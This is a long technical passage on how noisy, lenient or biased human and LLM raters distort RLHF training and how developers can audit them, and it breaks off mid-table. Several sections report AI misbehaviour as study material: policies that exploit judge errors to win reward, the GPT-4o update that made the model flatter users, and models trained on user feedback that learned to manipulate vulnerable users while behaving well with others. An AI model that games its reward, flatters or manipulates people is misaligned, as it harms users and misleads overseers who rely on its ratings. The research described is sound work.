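Suppose the true quality of the answers to a prompt has a standard deviation of 0.5. A careful judge, whose errors also have a standard deviation of 0.5, gives scores with a standard deviation of about 0.7, and half of their variance reflects true quality. An erratic judge, whose errors have a standard deviation of 2, gives scores with a standard deviation of about 2.1, and only 6% of their variance reflects true quality. Dividing by the standard deviation of each group's scores gives both sets of advantages a standard deviation of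 1, so the erratic judge's groups change the policy as much as the careful judge's.

Some of those changes go in the wrong direction. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that a judge's error can flip the sign of an advantage when the error is about as large as the answer's true gap from the group's mean. In this example, an answer that is half a point better than average gets a positive advantage 86% of the time from the careful judge, but only 61% from the erratic one.

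Without the division, the erratic judge's more widely spread scores would produce updates about three times as large as the careful judge's. The erratic judge's groups should have less influence than the careful judge's, but neither version of GRPO ensures this.

Division does more harm when the judge is equally noisy everywhere but some prompts produce answers of nearly equal quality, because it enlarges small random differences until they look like real ones. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, other things being equal, halving the variance of a prompt's rewards doubles the minimum error in its update. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested GRPO with and without the division, using a reward model as the rater. Leaving out the division raised the win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on a general benchmark and from 61.1% to 68.1% on creative writing, but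 made little difference on maths problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards. These results fit the explanation, although the experiment did not vary the noise directly. The case for dividing, given in *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), is that it evens out the size of updates and makes training more stable.

| Method | Effect of random noise | Effect of leniency when several raters score a prompt's answers | If one rater scores all of a prompt's answers |
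|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Favours erratic raters' answers | Favours lenient raters' answers | Leniency cancels, but an erratic rater still chooses badly |
| Filtering with one cut-off | A strict cut-off favours erratic raters' answers | Favours lenient raters' answers | Lenient and erratic raters' prompts still supply too many examples |
| DPO, highest against lowest | Puts too many erratic raters' answers on both sides of the pairs | Makes lenient raters' answers the preferred ones and severe raters' the rejected ones | Leniency cancels, but noise still reverses some pairs |
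| Policy gradient without division | Slows learning | Adds noise if assignment is random, and a bonus if the answer affects it | Leniency cancels on average |
| GRPO with division | Slows learning and can enlarge trivial differences | Can give one lenient rating the largest possible advantage | Leniency cancels, but noisy raters' groups get full-sized updates |

### Whether reinforcement learning tolerates noisy rewards

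A developer might accept cheap, unreliable ratings if random noise only slows policy-gradient training. Most of the evidence on whether it does comes from tasks where a verifier (a program or a model) marks each answer right (1) or wrong (0). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors and concludes that the kind of error matters more than how often it happens.

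They start with a simple factor. A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a right answer that it rejects. The signal factor is

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

J is the expected reward for a right answer minus the expected reward for a wrong one. If a rater marks 20% of right answers wrong and 20% of wrong answers right, right answers get an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.2, so J = 0.6. In the basic model of a rater, J corresponds to a, the rater's use of the scale, and the false-positive rate corresponds to b.

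*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) applies this to GRPO. The policy gradually produces more right answers if J is above zero, drifts if J is zero, and gets worse if J is negative. In the paper's model, any positive J leads to the same final accuracy with unlimited training, so as long as J stays positive, noise affects only the speed of learning. In experiments on Python programming tasks, the policy went from improving to getting worse at J = 0, as predicted.

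Noise can slow learning by more than J indicates, and it does so most on hard questions, because GRPO also divides by the standard deviation. With 20% errors of each kind, the signal falls to 60% of its clean size on questions the policy gets right half the time, and to 41% on questions it gets right 10% of the time.

Some models tolerate a lot of random error. In one study in the survey, a Qwen model scored 72.0% on a maths benchmark when 40% of questions had their rewards reversed, compared with 75.9% without errors. But a Llama model collapsed when 30% were reversed, although J was still 0.4. Errors can also lower the score a model reaches within a limited training budget. According to Gupta and Joshi, when Rad and colleagues set J to 0.3, final scores were between 14.6 and 16.0, compared with 20.8 for clean training.

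### Errors per group and errors per answer

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested how much it matters whether errors affect a whole group of answers or single answers. They trained models on short Python problems, using unit tests as the verifier, and reversed some of the test results. When they reversed results for whole groups, a Qwen model's scores late in training stayed within 1 point of its score without errors at error rates up to 20%, and were about 2 points lower at 30%. These figures are averages over a few runs, and the 95% confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

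At a 10% error rate, errors in single answers lowered the best scores of two models by 3.0 to 4.6 points, while errors that affected whole groups lowered them by 0.5 to 1.4. Most of these settings had only one or two runs, so the exact gap is uncertain.

The arithmetic helps explain this. If the verifier reverses its verdict on every answer in a group, each advantage changes sign but keeps its size. When this happens to a fraction p of groups, the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times the correct one, or 80% of it when p is 10%. Errors on single answers also change the sizes of the advantages within a group. Suppose one answer in eight is right, with an advantage of 2.65. If the verifier also accepts one wrong answer, both get 1.73. If it misjudges each answer with a 10% chance, the chance that it accepts at least one of the seven wrong answers is 52%.

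Ordinary rater noise is the more damaging kind, because a tired rater misjudges one answer and not the next. Reversing a whole group is more like using the wrong answer key or reading the scale backwards. The most reassuring results on noise therefore apply to whole-group reversals, which raters probably make less often.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with LLM judges. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best true score was 0.871, close to the 0.900 from clean training. With a 4-billion-parameter judge it was 0.704, and later in training the judge's rewards rose while the true score fell. This would happen if the policy had learned to exploit the judge's errors, but the experiment doesn't prove that it did.

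### Errors that the policy can learn

A policy can learn to exploit an error if the error depends on something in the answer. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by adding errors to an otherwise perfect verifier for arithmetic problems. With clean rewards, their models' accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. Random errors mostly delayed learning. Consistently rejecting correct answers in a certain format also mostly delayed it, because the policy learned to avoid that format.

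Consistently accepting wrong answers did lasting damage. When the verifier accepted any number close to the right one, it soon accepted nearly every wrong answer the policy gave. Almost all answers then earned full reward, and the policy stopped improving. When the verifier accepted any answer with a certain feature in its wording, the result depended on the feature. Accuracy levelled off at 64% with one feature but fell to 0.6% with another, because the second feature came with a method that gave wrong answers.

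The initial error rate did not predict these results. In one comparison, the verifier accepted wrong answers on only one side of the correct number instead of both. It made fewer errors at first, but the policy ended up worse. Checking a rater's accuracy only once, before training, can therefore miss the errors that most harm the policy.

Policies have also learned to exploit such errors in real LLM judges. In one study in the survey, 94% of a policy's outputs became the same empty phrase because the judge accepted it.

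If one rater in a hundred gives jokes two extra points and outputs are assigned to raters at random, a joke raises the expected score by only 0.02 points. If all hundred raters do this, a joke raises the score by two points every time. This kind of bias is therefore worst when raters share it, whereas noise and leniency matter mostly because raters differ.

### The case against tolerance

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute the claim that training tolerates bad data. They found that at least 16% of the answer keys in a set of maths problems, which earlier researchers had treated as entirely wrong, were right. After they removed those keys, a model trained on the remaining wrong ones scored 8 to 10% below a model trained on correct keys, and no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the right format.

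They also tested natural human errors. In 600 examples of translating questions into database queries, they found and corrected mistakes in 62%. Models trained on the corrected examples were 5.7 to 12.1% more accurate than models trained on the originals.

The two sides tested different errors. Plesner and colleagues reversed rewards at random and drew new errors each time a problem came up, so the errors could cancel. A wrong answer key stays wrong every time. It rejects every right answer, so the false-negative rate for that question is 100% and J is zero or negative. Zhu and Kang's wrong keys also came from the model's own mistakes, so the policy was often rewarded for errors it already tended to make. J can be high on average even when it is negative on some questions. If 10% of questions have wrong keys that accept 30% of the policy's wrong answers, and the rest are graded without error,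 J is −0.3 on those questions but 0.87 on average.

Gupta and Joshi reconcile the two results in much the same way, and the distinction also applies to raters. If a randomly chosen rater scores each new answer, the errors mostly cancel. Stored ratings, which filtering and most DPO training reuse, repeat the same errors on every pass through the data. Correcting rewards for known error rates can help with random errors but did not reliably help with Zhu and Kang's wrong keys.

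Random errors can still do harm. Gupta and Joshi report that in *Noise-corrected GRPO* they lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points depending on the model, although some of that loss may come from the training settings. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy use a Qwen model, and most of the tasks are mathematical. One Qwen maths model gained 21.4 points from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones, so an improvement under noisy rewards may be weak evidence about the rewards' quality. The survey largely leaves out reward models trained on human preferences, and a developer who relies on human ratings should not treat 20% or 40% as a safe level of error.

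### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal and made the model flatter users. This shows what can happen when a company changes whose ratings count. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good before release, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. The user trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward signal, so if users rated flattering answers too highly in training, they would probably do so in the trial too.

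This case supports part of the mechanism. In the assignment formula's terms, users' leniency depended on the answer, so the policy could earn the bonus by being agreeable. But the case doesn't show that erratic or unusually lenient users had too much influence, because OpenAI published no breakdown by user. It also doesn't show how much the thumbs data contributed, because the update changed how the model used memory and newer data too, and OpenAI said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift.

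Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models to get positive ratings from simulated users, some of whom would reward manipulative answers. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. A developer who checked only the average quality of answers across all users could easily miss the manipulation.

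## Assigning and auditing raters

Developers can't find the few raters who reward bad answers unless the data show who gave each score. Most public preference datasets record too little of this information. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested how consistently people rate. They used PRISM and PluriHarms because more widely used datasets lack the repeated items or timestamps they needed.

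A new rating project can collect this information from the start with almost no extra effort. For each rating, the log should record the rater's ID, the prompt, the output, the raw score, the time, the order in which the answers appeared and the version of the instructions. For an LLM judge, it should also record the exact model version, the judge's prompt and the sampling settings.

### Random assignment within a topic

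If raters choose their own tasks, a low average score can come from a severe rater or from a rater who chose prompts that models answer badly. Random assignment rules out the second explanation, apart from chance differences in the prompts. The developer can assign raters at random within each topic, so that programmers don't have to rate poetry. But the topic has to be determined from the prompt alone, or the policy could learn to produce answers that get sent to a lenient team.

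The developer must also decide how much work each rater gets. Many platforms set no limit, so the fastest raters do most of it. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) studied this choice in evaluations of machine translation. Professional translators marked errors in translations of 181 documents by 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems, with three translators for each document. The researchers then simulated smaller studies from subsets of these ratings and measured how often a repeat study confirmed the direction of every significant difference the first had found.

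Dividing the work equally among raters made rankings more stable in the German data but less stable in the Chinese data. Riley and colleagues still recommend equal shares, along with training and clear guidelines to limit the noise they blame for the Chinese result. Despite the mixed evidence, capping each rater's workload limits how much damage one erratic rater can do.

### Keeping a prompt's answers together

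The same study gives much clearer support for having one rater score all the answers to a prompt. In the German data, system rankings were about twice as stable when one translator rated every system's version of a document as when the researchers assigned each translation separately. A strict translator then lowered every system's score on that document, not just some of them.

Riley and colleagues also tried giving each translator the same number of outputs from every system, but from different documents. This helped less, probably because translators also react differently to particular documents. Their raters were experts, and the study aimed to rank systems rather than train one, but a rater's leniency cancels out in training for the same reason.

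A panel that scores all of a prompt's answers also limits the effect of any one erratic rater, at a higher cost.

### Making raters overlap

If each prompt had only one rater, no two people would ever score the same output, and it would be hard to compare them. The developer should therefore send some prompts to two or more raters. This overlap is called linkage. Here are two ways of sharing out batches of prompts among four raters:

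- **Connected:** Ana – batch 1 – Ben – batch 2 – Carla – batch 3 – Dev
- **Disconnected:** Ana – batch 1 – Ben, and separately Carla – batch 2 – Dev

In the connected design, suppose Ben scores batch 1 one point higher than Ana does, Carla scores batch 2 half a point higher than Ben, and Dev scores batch 3 one point lower than Carla. Dev is then half a point more lenient than Ana, although they scored none of the same outputs.

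In the disconnected design, suppose the scores in batch 2 are two points higher than those in batch 1. Carla and Dev may be lenient, or batch 2 may contain better answers, and it's impossible to tell which from the scores alone. If the developer assigned prompts to batches at random, a large gap in quality is unlikely, but small differences in leniency will still be hard to detect.

Riley and colleagues' two datasets assign raters differently. In one, seven German translators rated seven batches in overlapping groups of three. A, B and C rated the first batch, B, C and D the second, and so on round to G, A and B. In the other, six Chinese translators worked in two groups of three with no documents in common.

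Errors accumulate along long chains. With careful raters (σ = 0.5) and 25 shared outputs per link, the standard error of the estimated difference is 0.14 between neighbours and 0.24 between Ana and Dev. Having every rater score the same small set of outputs avoids this because it links each rater directly to all the others.

### Mixing raters as well as adding ratings

Developers often respond to noisy ratings by collecting three per output. How much this helps depends on who gives them. In the earlier example, erratic raters (σ = 2) rated only 10% of the outputs and careful raters (σ = 0.5) rated the rest, but the erratic raters gave 54% of the scores above 2.5.

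Suppose each output now gets three ratings, all from the same type of rater, as could happen if one vendor's poorly trained team handled whole batches. Averaging divides each type's noise variance by three. The standard deviation of the averaged ratings is then 1.04 for careful raters and 1.53 for erratic ones, so 0.8% and 5.1% of their outputs pass. This means 73 outputs rated by careful raters pass and 51 rated by erratic ones, so erratic raters still account for 41% of the outputs that pass.

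If the developer instead draws the three raters at random from the whole pool, most erratic ratings are averaged with two careful ones:

| Design | Erratic raters' share of the ratings behind outputs above 2.5 | Average true quality of those outputs |
|---|---|---|
| One rating per output | 54% | 1.46 |
| Three ratings, all from one type of rater | 41% | 2.10 |
| Three ratings, raters drawn at random | 20% | 2.26 |

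Mixing costs nothing extra and halves the erratic raters' share.

A panel of raters works less well if its members make the same errors at the same time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* illustrates this with a standard formula from survey statistics. If N raters work in groups of n, and the correlation between ratings within a group is ρ, they provide as much information as N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent raters. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of only 0.1, the formula gives about 48. The 0.1 is an assumption, since nobody seems to have measured the correlation among preference raters, but the possibility of shared errors is a good reason to draw a panel from several vendors and shifts.

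### How many ratings each output needs

Google researchers studied this question for benchmarks, which they treat as a way to compare two models. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) conclude that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that reliable results often require more than ten.

In *Forest vs Tree* (2025), Pandita, Korn and colleagues fitted a simulator to datasets in which several people had labelled each item, for example for toxicity or chatbot safety. The simulator produced responses from two models, one whose responses matched people's and one whose responses differed slightly. The researchers then varied the number of items and the number of raters per item, up to 50,000 ratings in total, and checked how reliably a statistical test could tell the two models apart.

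On every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough for at least one measure of performance, and the smallest sufficient design almost always had more than ten raters per item. Adding items generally helped more than adding raters when the measure only required a model to match the majority label, but adding raters helped more when the model had to match the whole spread of opinion. An earlier paper, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), found that, for the same budget, as many as 100 ratings per item could give more reproducible results than fewer.

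These simulations treat every rating as coming from a new person, but real raters score many items and bring the same habits to each. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for this, and the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 on a chatbot safety dataset and from 9 to 20 on a toxicity dataset.

Riley and colleagues found the opposite. With a fixed budget, rating each translation once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many translations twice. They were comparing average scores across many documents, and documents varied more than translators did. One rating per item is enough to estimate an average, but it can't show how much raters disagree about that item.

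None of these papers studied training. As explained earlier, one rating per answer is usually the best value for plain policy-gradient training, while extra ratings help more with filters and best-of-n. If designers want to preserve disagreement on a sensitive topic, the Google results suggest using ten or more raters, but averaging their ratings into a single score would hide that disagreement.

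### What each audit can find

Even a well-designed project will have some unreliable raters. No single check finds all of them.

| Audit | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Gold items | Inaccurate or random ratings | Errors on outputs with no agreed answer |
| Hidden repeats | Erratic ratings | Leniency, and any bad rule that a rater applies consistently |
| Reversed order | Choosing by position | Biases unrelated to position |
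| Agreement between raters | Raters who differ from the rest | Errors that most raters share |
| Severity check | Lenient and severe raters | Random noise, and leniency shared by the whole pool |
| Drift check | Changes during a shift or after an update | Errors present from the start |

### Gold items

A gold item is a test item with a known correct rating, mixed into a rater's ordinary work. Chance affects the results, so a developer needs surprisingly many gold items to tell a good rater from a mediocre one.

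Suppose a developer wants to keep raters who are 80% accurate and drop those who are 70% accurate, with about a 5% risk of error in each direction. For accuracies p₁ and p₂, the number of gold items needed is approximately

n = [1.645 · (√(p₁(1 − p₁)) + √(p₂(1 − p₂))) / (p₁ − p₂)]²

In the formula, 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 5% in one tail of a normal distribution. For rater accuracies of 80% and 70%, the formula gives (1.645 × 0.858 / 0.1)², or about 200 gold items per rater, with a pass mark of 151. With only 20 gold items and a pass mark of 16, the developer would drop 37% of the better raters and keep 24% of the worse ones.

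The test needs 200 gold items to be reliable, so if gold items make up 5% of the work, a rater has to complete 4,000 ratings first. At an hour per task, as in the Claude Code project, the gold items alone would take five working weeks. Gold items are much better at catching people who answer at random, because about 25 are enough to distinguish 80% accuracy from 50%.

Test items with known answers can expose raters who accept whatever they are shown. Slator's *Google Translation Evaluation 2025* describes a study in which researchers planted false error marks in translations. Most raters deleted the false marks, but a minority kept around 80% of them. A handful of test items is enough to reveal a failure rate that high.

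Gold items tend to be easier than ordinary items because they need an agreed answer. Ghafouri and colleagues report that people who passed attention checks and rated clear cases consistently were still inconsistent on other cases. Developers should therefore include some difficult gold items, and replace them before raters learn to recognise them.

### Hidden repeats

When there is no agreed answer, a rater can be checked by having an expert re-rate some of their work, or by giving them the same item twice without telling them. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods. In its model, a rater pays attention to a share η of the comparisons and picks at random on the rest, and the company wants to estimate η.

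Checking annotators against an expert works badly when people's preferences differ. Suppose people split 70 to 30 on every pair of answers. An attentive annotator and an attentive expert would agree on 58% of pairs (0.7² + 0.3²), while someone who flips a coin would agree with the expert on 50%. For three of four preference datasets, researchers calculated that an expert would have to check roughly 100 to 500 comparisons per annotator, even if the expert knew exactly how opinion was divided on each one. The fourth dataset had clearer preferences and needed far fewer.

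Hidden repeats avoid this problem because they compare annotators with themselves. The chance that both answers match is

P(match) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

where δ/2 is the chance that an attentive annotator gives two different answers. If δ is 0.1, a fully attentive annotator matches 95% of the time and one who pays attention to 80% of the pairs matches 86% of the time. By the formula used for gold items, about 107 repeats can tell them apart. Comparing the same two people with an expert on pairs that split 70 to 30 would take about 10,000 checks.

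The model's weak point is its assumption that careless raters choose at random. A rater who always picks the longer answer matches every time, so they look perfectly attentive.

Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency in real data by comparing scores that the same person in PRISM had given to nearly identical conversations. In 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%), the scores were at least 15 points apart on the 100-point scale. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

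In PluriHarms, 35.7% of paired ratings for similar prompts were at least 15 points apart. This figure overstates rater inconsistency because in four of the seven prompt pairs, one prompt was more harmful than the other. For the three pairs that differed only in wording, 29% of paired ratings were more than 15 points apart.

Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's harm label for 18.6% of the prompts. The more consistent half of the raters rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. Filtering by consistency can therefore change what a model learns, but the new labels aren't necessarily better. Someone who gives every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent, so the filter may partly have selected severe raters. Ghafouri and colleagues don't establish whether filtering would improve a reward model. They also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained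 almost none of the inconsistency, so a questionnaire at recruitment is unlikely to replace repeated prompts.

### Reversed order and agreement

A rater who always picks the answer on the left will pass a hidden repeat that keeps the answers in the same order. If the developer swaps the two answers the second time, this rater will contradict the earlier choice every time. For LLM judges, running each comparison in both orders requires only a second call.

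Position bias can also be detected without repeating comparisons. If the software randomizes the order, an unbiased rater picks the left-hand answer about half the time. By the gold-item formula, about 265 ordinary comparisons are enough to distinguish a rater who picks it 60% of the time from one who picks it 50% of the time.

Agreement between raters is the most commonly reported check. The raw percentage can mislead because raters sometimes agree by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

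κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each mark 90% of answers as safe and agree on 85% of them. Labelling at random in those proportions would produce 82% agreement (0.9² + 0.1²), so kappa is 0.03 / 0.18, or 0.17, which is poor. If each had marked half the answers as safe, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. For numerical scores, weighted kappa counts close scores as partial agreement.

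A low kappa shows that raters disagree, but not which rater is wrong. If two of three raters reward length and the third judges content, the third rater looks like the outlier. The Dawid–Skene model, which the next section covers, estimates each rater's reliability from the whole pattern of disagreement, without needing known answers.

Agreement also depends on whether raters' rankings are compared over many documents or on a single one. Riley and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Pairs of Chinese translators ranked the systems more alike than pairs of German translators did over all the documents they shared (0.85 against 0.69), but less alike on single documents (0.29 against 0.40). The lower, single-document figures are the relevant ones for a developer who selects individual outputs.

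### Severity, halo and version changes in LLM judges

The developer checks how lenient raters are by comparing their average scores on the same outputs. If two raters are careful (σ = 0.5), about 22 shared outputs are enough to tell a half-point difference in leniency from no difference, with a 5% risk of error each way. The developer can't detect this difference from correlations or most rankings, because they stay the same when a rater adds a constant to every score.

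*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) shows how much such statistics can hide. The study was pre-registered, with its hypotheses and analysis fixed before data collection. Twelve LLM judges from four providers scored 977 Portuguese essays, and eleven of the judges also scored 1,400 English ones, at least three times each.

On the Portuguese essays, which are scored from 0 to 1,000, the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the most severe averaged 189 below. Yet every judge's scores correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56. On the English essays, the standard deviation of the judges' severity was 8 to 15 times what the gap between two trained human raters would imply. A developer who picked judges by correlation and then pooled their raw scores would mostly keep outputs that the lenient judges had scored.

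Rewording the instructions barely changed the ranking of judges by severity in Portuguese but changed it a good deal in English. Severity estimates may therefore apply only to the prompt the developer tested.

Hidden repeats would not have caught any of this, because each judge's scores were stable after one or two calls. Averaging more calls did not make the scores accurate.

Sunkavalli also tested for halo, the tendency to let an overall impression affect separate scores for, say, grammar and argument. The registered comparison suggested that the judges had slightly more halo than trained people, but it used different essays and scoring criteria for the two groups. When judges and people scored the same essays on the same criteria, no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters, so it remains unclear whether judges are more prone to it than people. Asking for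 each score in a separate call roughly halved the halo.

Judges' severity also shifted in all five version changes in the study, by between 19 and 133 points. The largest came when Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced Sonnet 4.5 and scores fell by 133. If a developer made that switch halfway through a project and kept the same cut-off, outputs rated before the switch would dominate the training set.

Re-scoring a fixed set of outputs at each update can catch shifts in a rater's severity. In an analysis added after registration, re-scoring 20 essays detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. The smallest shift needed about 100 essays. Agreement with human scores also changed in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had expected it to stay the same. Tracking agreement can therefore reveal some shifts, but not their direction or size.

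These were essay graders on one hosting service, and newer models have replaced many of them. The shifts may be larger or smaller for judges of chatbot answers, but the checks apply to any judge.

### Drift in human raters

A human rater's ratings may change over a shift. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* suggests that raters may become strained by distressing prompts in the preference work itself or by earlier safety labelling for the same vendor. The paper predicts that strained raters would increasingly prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional validation.

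This is a hypothesis. The paper presents no measurements of drift in preference raters, and most of its evidence about strain comes from content moderation.

It does explain how to use ordinary logs to look for rater drift. The developer can plot choices against time on task, the length of breaks and the recent share of distressing prompts. The developer can also check whether many raters changed together after new instructions or a vendor's policy change. A pattern caused by drift should persist after accounting for the topic, the model that wrote the answers and the version of the instructions. If it disappears, the work probably changed rather than the raters.

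Detecting small drifts takes a lot of data. In the basic model, detecting a fall of 0.3 points between the start and end of a careful rater's shift takes about 300 ratings from each end, pooled over many days. Fewer ratings are needed if the rater scores the same few outputs at both times, because differences in quality between outputs then cancel.

A shift shared by all raters is the hardest to detect from their ratings alone, because agreement stays high. Gold items or an outside panel can reveal it if they cover the kinds of prompts where it occurs.

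### Paying for quality

Audits also change behaviour if pay depends on them. Liu, Wang and colleagues compare a fixed bonus for passing a quality threshold with pay that rises in proportion to the share of checks passed. They measure how far the company falls short of what it could achieve by observing effort directly.

For a risk-averse annotator, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) with the bonus and 1/n with proportional pay, where n is the number of checks. Going from 100 to 400 checks cuts the shortfall to about 44% of its former size with the bonus and 25% with proportional pay. A bonus makes a large payment depend on a few borderline checks, so a careful annotator can lose it through bad luck.

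The result comes from mathematics and simulations, not from an experiment with paid annotators. It also assumes that raters can pass more checks only by putting in more effort. If the company pays for consistency on hidden repeats, a rater can easily earn the full amount by always choosing the longer answer. Pay should therefore depend on gold items as well as repeats.

### Choosing whom to ask

Once a developer has estimated how reliable each rater is, an algorithm can choose whom to ask next. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) shows that the most accurate rater available isn't always the best choice, because raters' mistakes reveal how close two answers are in quality.

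A rater who follows the Bradley–Terry formula with a reliability factor of β = 10 picks the better answer 99% of the time when the gap in quality is 0.5 and practically always when it is 2. These choices show which answer is better but give almost no information about how much better. With β = 1, the rater is right 62% of the time for the small gap and 88% for the large one, so repeated choices reveal the size of the gap. The size matters for a reward model that has to predict how good answers are, but not for a developer who only needs the better of two.

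Barnett and colleagues simulated restaurant recommendations with 21 raters whose β ranged from 0 to 4. At each step, their algorithm asked the rater whose answer would most improve the estimated reward on average. Over 100 questions, this method estimated the reward more accurately than always asking the most reliable rater or choosing one at random. The algorithm started with accurate raters to learn which features people liked, then moved to noisier raters to learn how much people liked those features.

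In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) let the algorithm choose when to ask as well as whom. Their simulated system recommended conferences to a student and could consult three professors, with β = 0, 0.01 and 50. Choosing both when and whom to ask earned more reward than picking the professor at random or asking questions only during a fixed initial period.

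The comparison with fixed schedules is less impressive than it looks, because those schedules always consulted the professor with β = 0.01. Even for the largest gap in the paper's example, 7 points, this professor is right only 51.7% of the time. The paper suggests that the professor's mistakes can reveal the size of a gap. A moderately noisy rater can be informative in this way, but this professor's answers are so close to random that it would take about 27,000 questions to tell a gap of 7 from a gap of 3, which makes them useless in practice.

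Both simulations assume that raters share the same values and have no constant biases, and that the algorithm has each rater's true β, which Freedman and colleagues also give a way to estimate. If the estimate is wrong, the algorithm can treat a careless choice as evidence that two answers are close. Choosing raters deliberately also replaces random assignment, so the most accurate people may get all the unfamiliar prompts. Developers who use such an algorithm should keep assigning part of the work at random so that raters remain comparable.

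## Estimating reliability from disagreement with the Dawid–Skene model

Gold items measure a rater's accuracy only where the right answer is already known. In medicine, several doctors may record different answers from the same patient, with no way to find out which is true. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates even in such cases, from the pattern of disagreement. Developers can use the same model for people and LLM judges who label outputs. It works well when raters make mistakes independently, but its estimates can be badly wrong when raters make the same mistakes.

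### How agreement reveals accuracy

Suppose three raters mark the same outputs as good or bad. Rater 1 is right 90% of the time, and raters 2 and 3 are right 60% of the time. Their mistakes are independent, and each rater is equally accurate on good and bad outputs. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

- Raters 1 and 2 agree on 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of outputs.
- Raters 1 and 3 also agree on 58%.
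- Raters 2 and 3 agree on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%.

A developer who sees only these percentages can recover the accuracies. Let m = 2 × agreement − 1, which gives 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04, and let a rater's edge be e = 2 × accuracy − 1. When errors are independent, the m for each pair is the product of the two raters' edges, so

e₁² = m₁₂ · m₁₃ / m₂₃ = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64

Rater 1's edge is therefore 0.8, which means an accuracy of 90%.

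Two raters would not be enough, because one agreement percentage can't determine two accuracies. An edge of −0.8 also fits the equation and would mean rater 1 is wrong 90% of the time. The developer has to rule this out by assuming that most raters do better than chance.

### The model and its algorithm

Dawid–Skene works with categories, such as good and bad, so a hidden true label takes the place of true quality q. The share of outputs whose true label is k is π_k. Each rater r has a confusion matrix θ_r, in which θ_r(k, l) is the chance that the rater gives label l to an output whose true label is k. A lenient rater's matrix might look like this:

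| True label | Rater says "good" | Rater says "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 95% | 5% |
| Bad | 50% | 50% |

This rater accepts nearly all the good outputs but also half of the bad ones. If both rows were the same, the ratings would carry no information. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) gives the example of a rater who has a 40% chance of saying "yes" whatever the true answer is.

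The model assumes conditional independence: among outputs with the same true label, one rater's mistake says nothing about whether another rater will make one. The likelihood, which is the probability of all the observed ratings, is then

L = ∏ᵢ Σₖ π_k ∏ᵣ θ_r(k, y_ir)

Here y_ir is the label that rater r gave output i. The sum covers every possible true label because the correct one is unknown. The last product needs to include only the raters who labelled that output. The documentation of Stan, a statistical programming language, describes this extension for raters who don't see every item.

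The developer wants the π and θ that maximize L. If the true labels were known, the developer could count each rater's mistakes, and if the error rates were known, the developer could work out the most probable labels. Expectation–maximization (EM) alternates between these two calculations, starting from a guess at T_i(k), the probability that output i has true label k. The usual first guess is the share of raters who voted for k.

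The maximization step estimates the error rates, using these probabilities as fractional counts:

π_k = average of T_i(k) over all outputs

θ_r(k, l) = (sum of T_i(k) over outputs that r labelled l) / (sum of T_i(k) over all outputs that r labelled)

The expectation step uses those error rates to update the label probabilities:

T_i(k) = π_k ∏ᵣ θ_r(k, y_ir) / Σⱼ π_j ∏ᵣ θ_r(j, y_ir)

The developer repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. No round can lower the likelihood, and Dawid and Skene call the method "slow but sure". However, it can settle on a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall, so the result depends on the first guess. Toloka, a data-labelling company, provides a ready-made version in its Crowd-Kit software.

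### Two rounds by hand

Four raters label eight outputs. The last three columns give the probability that each output is good, at the start and after each round.

| Output | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dev | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
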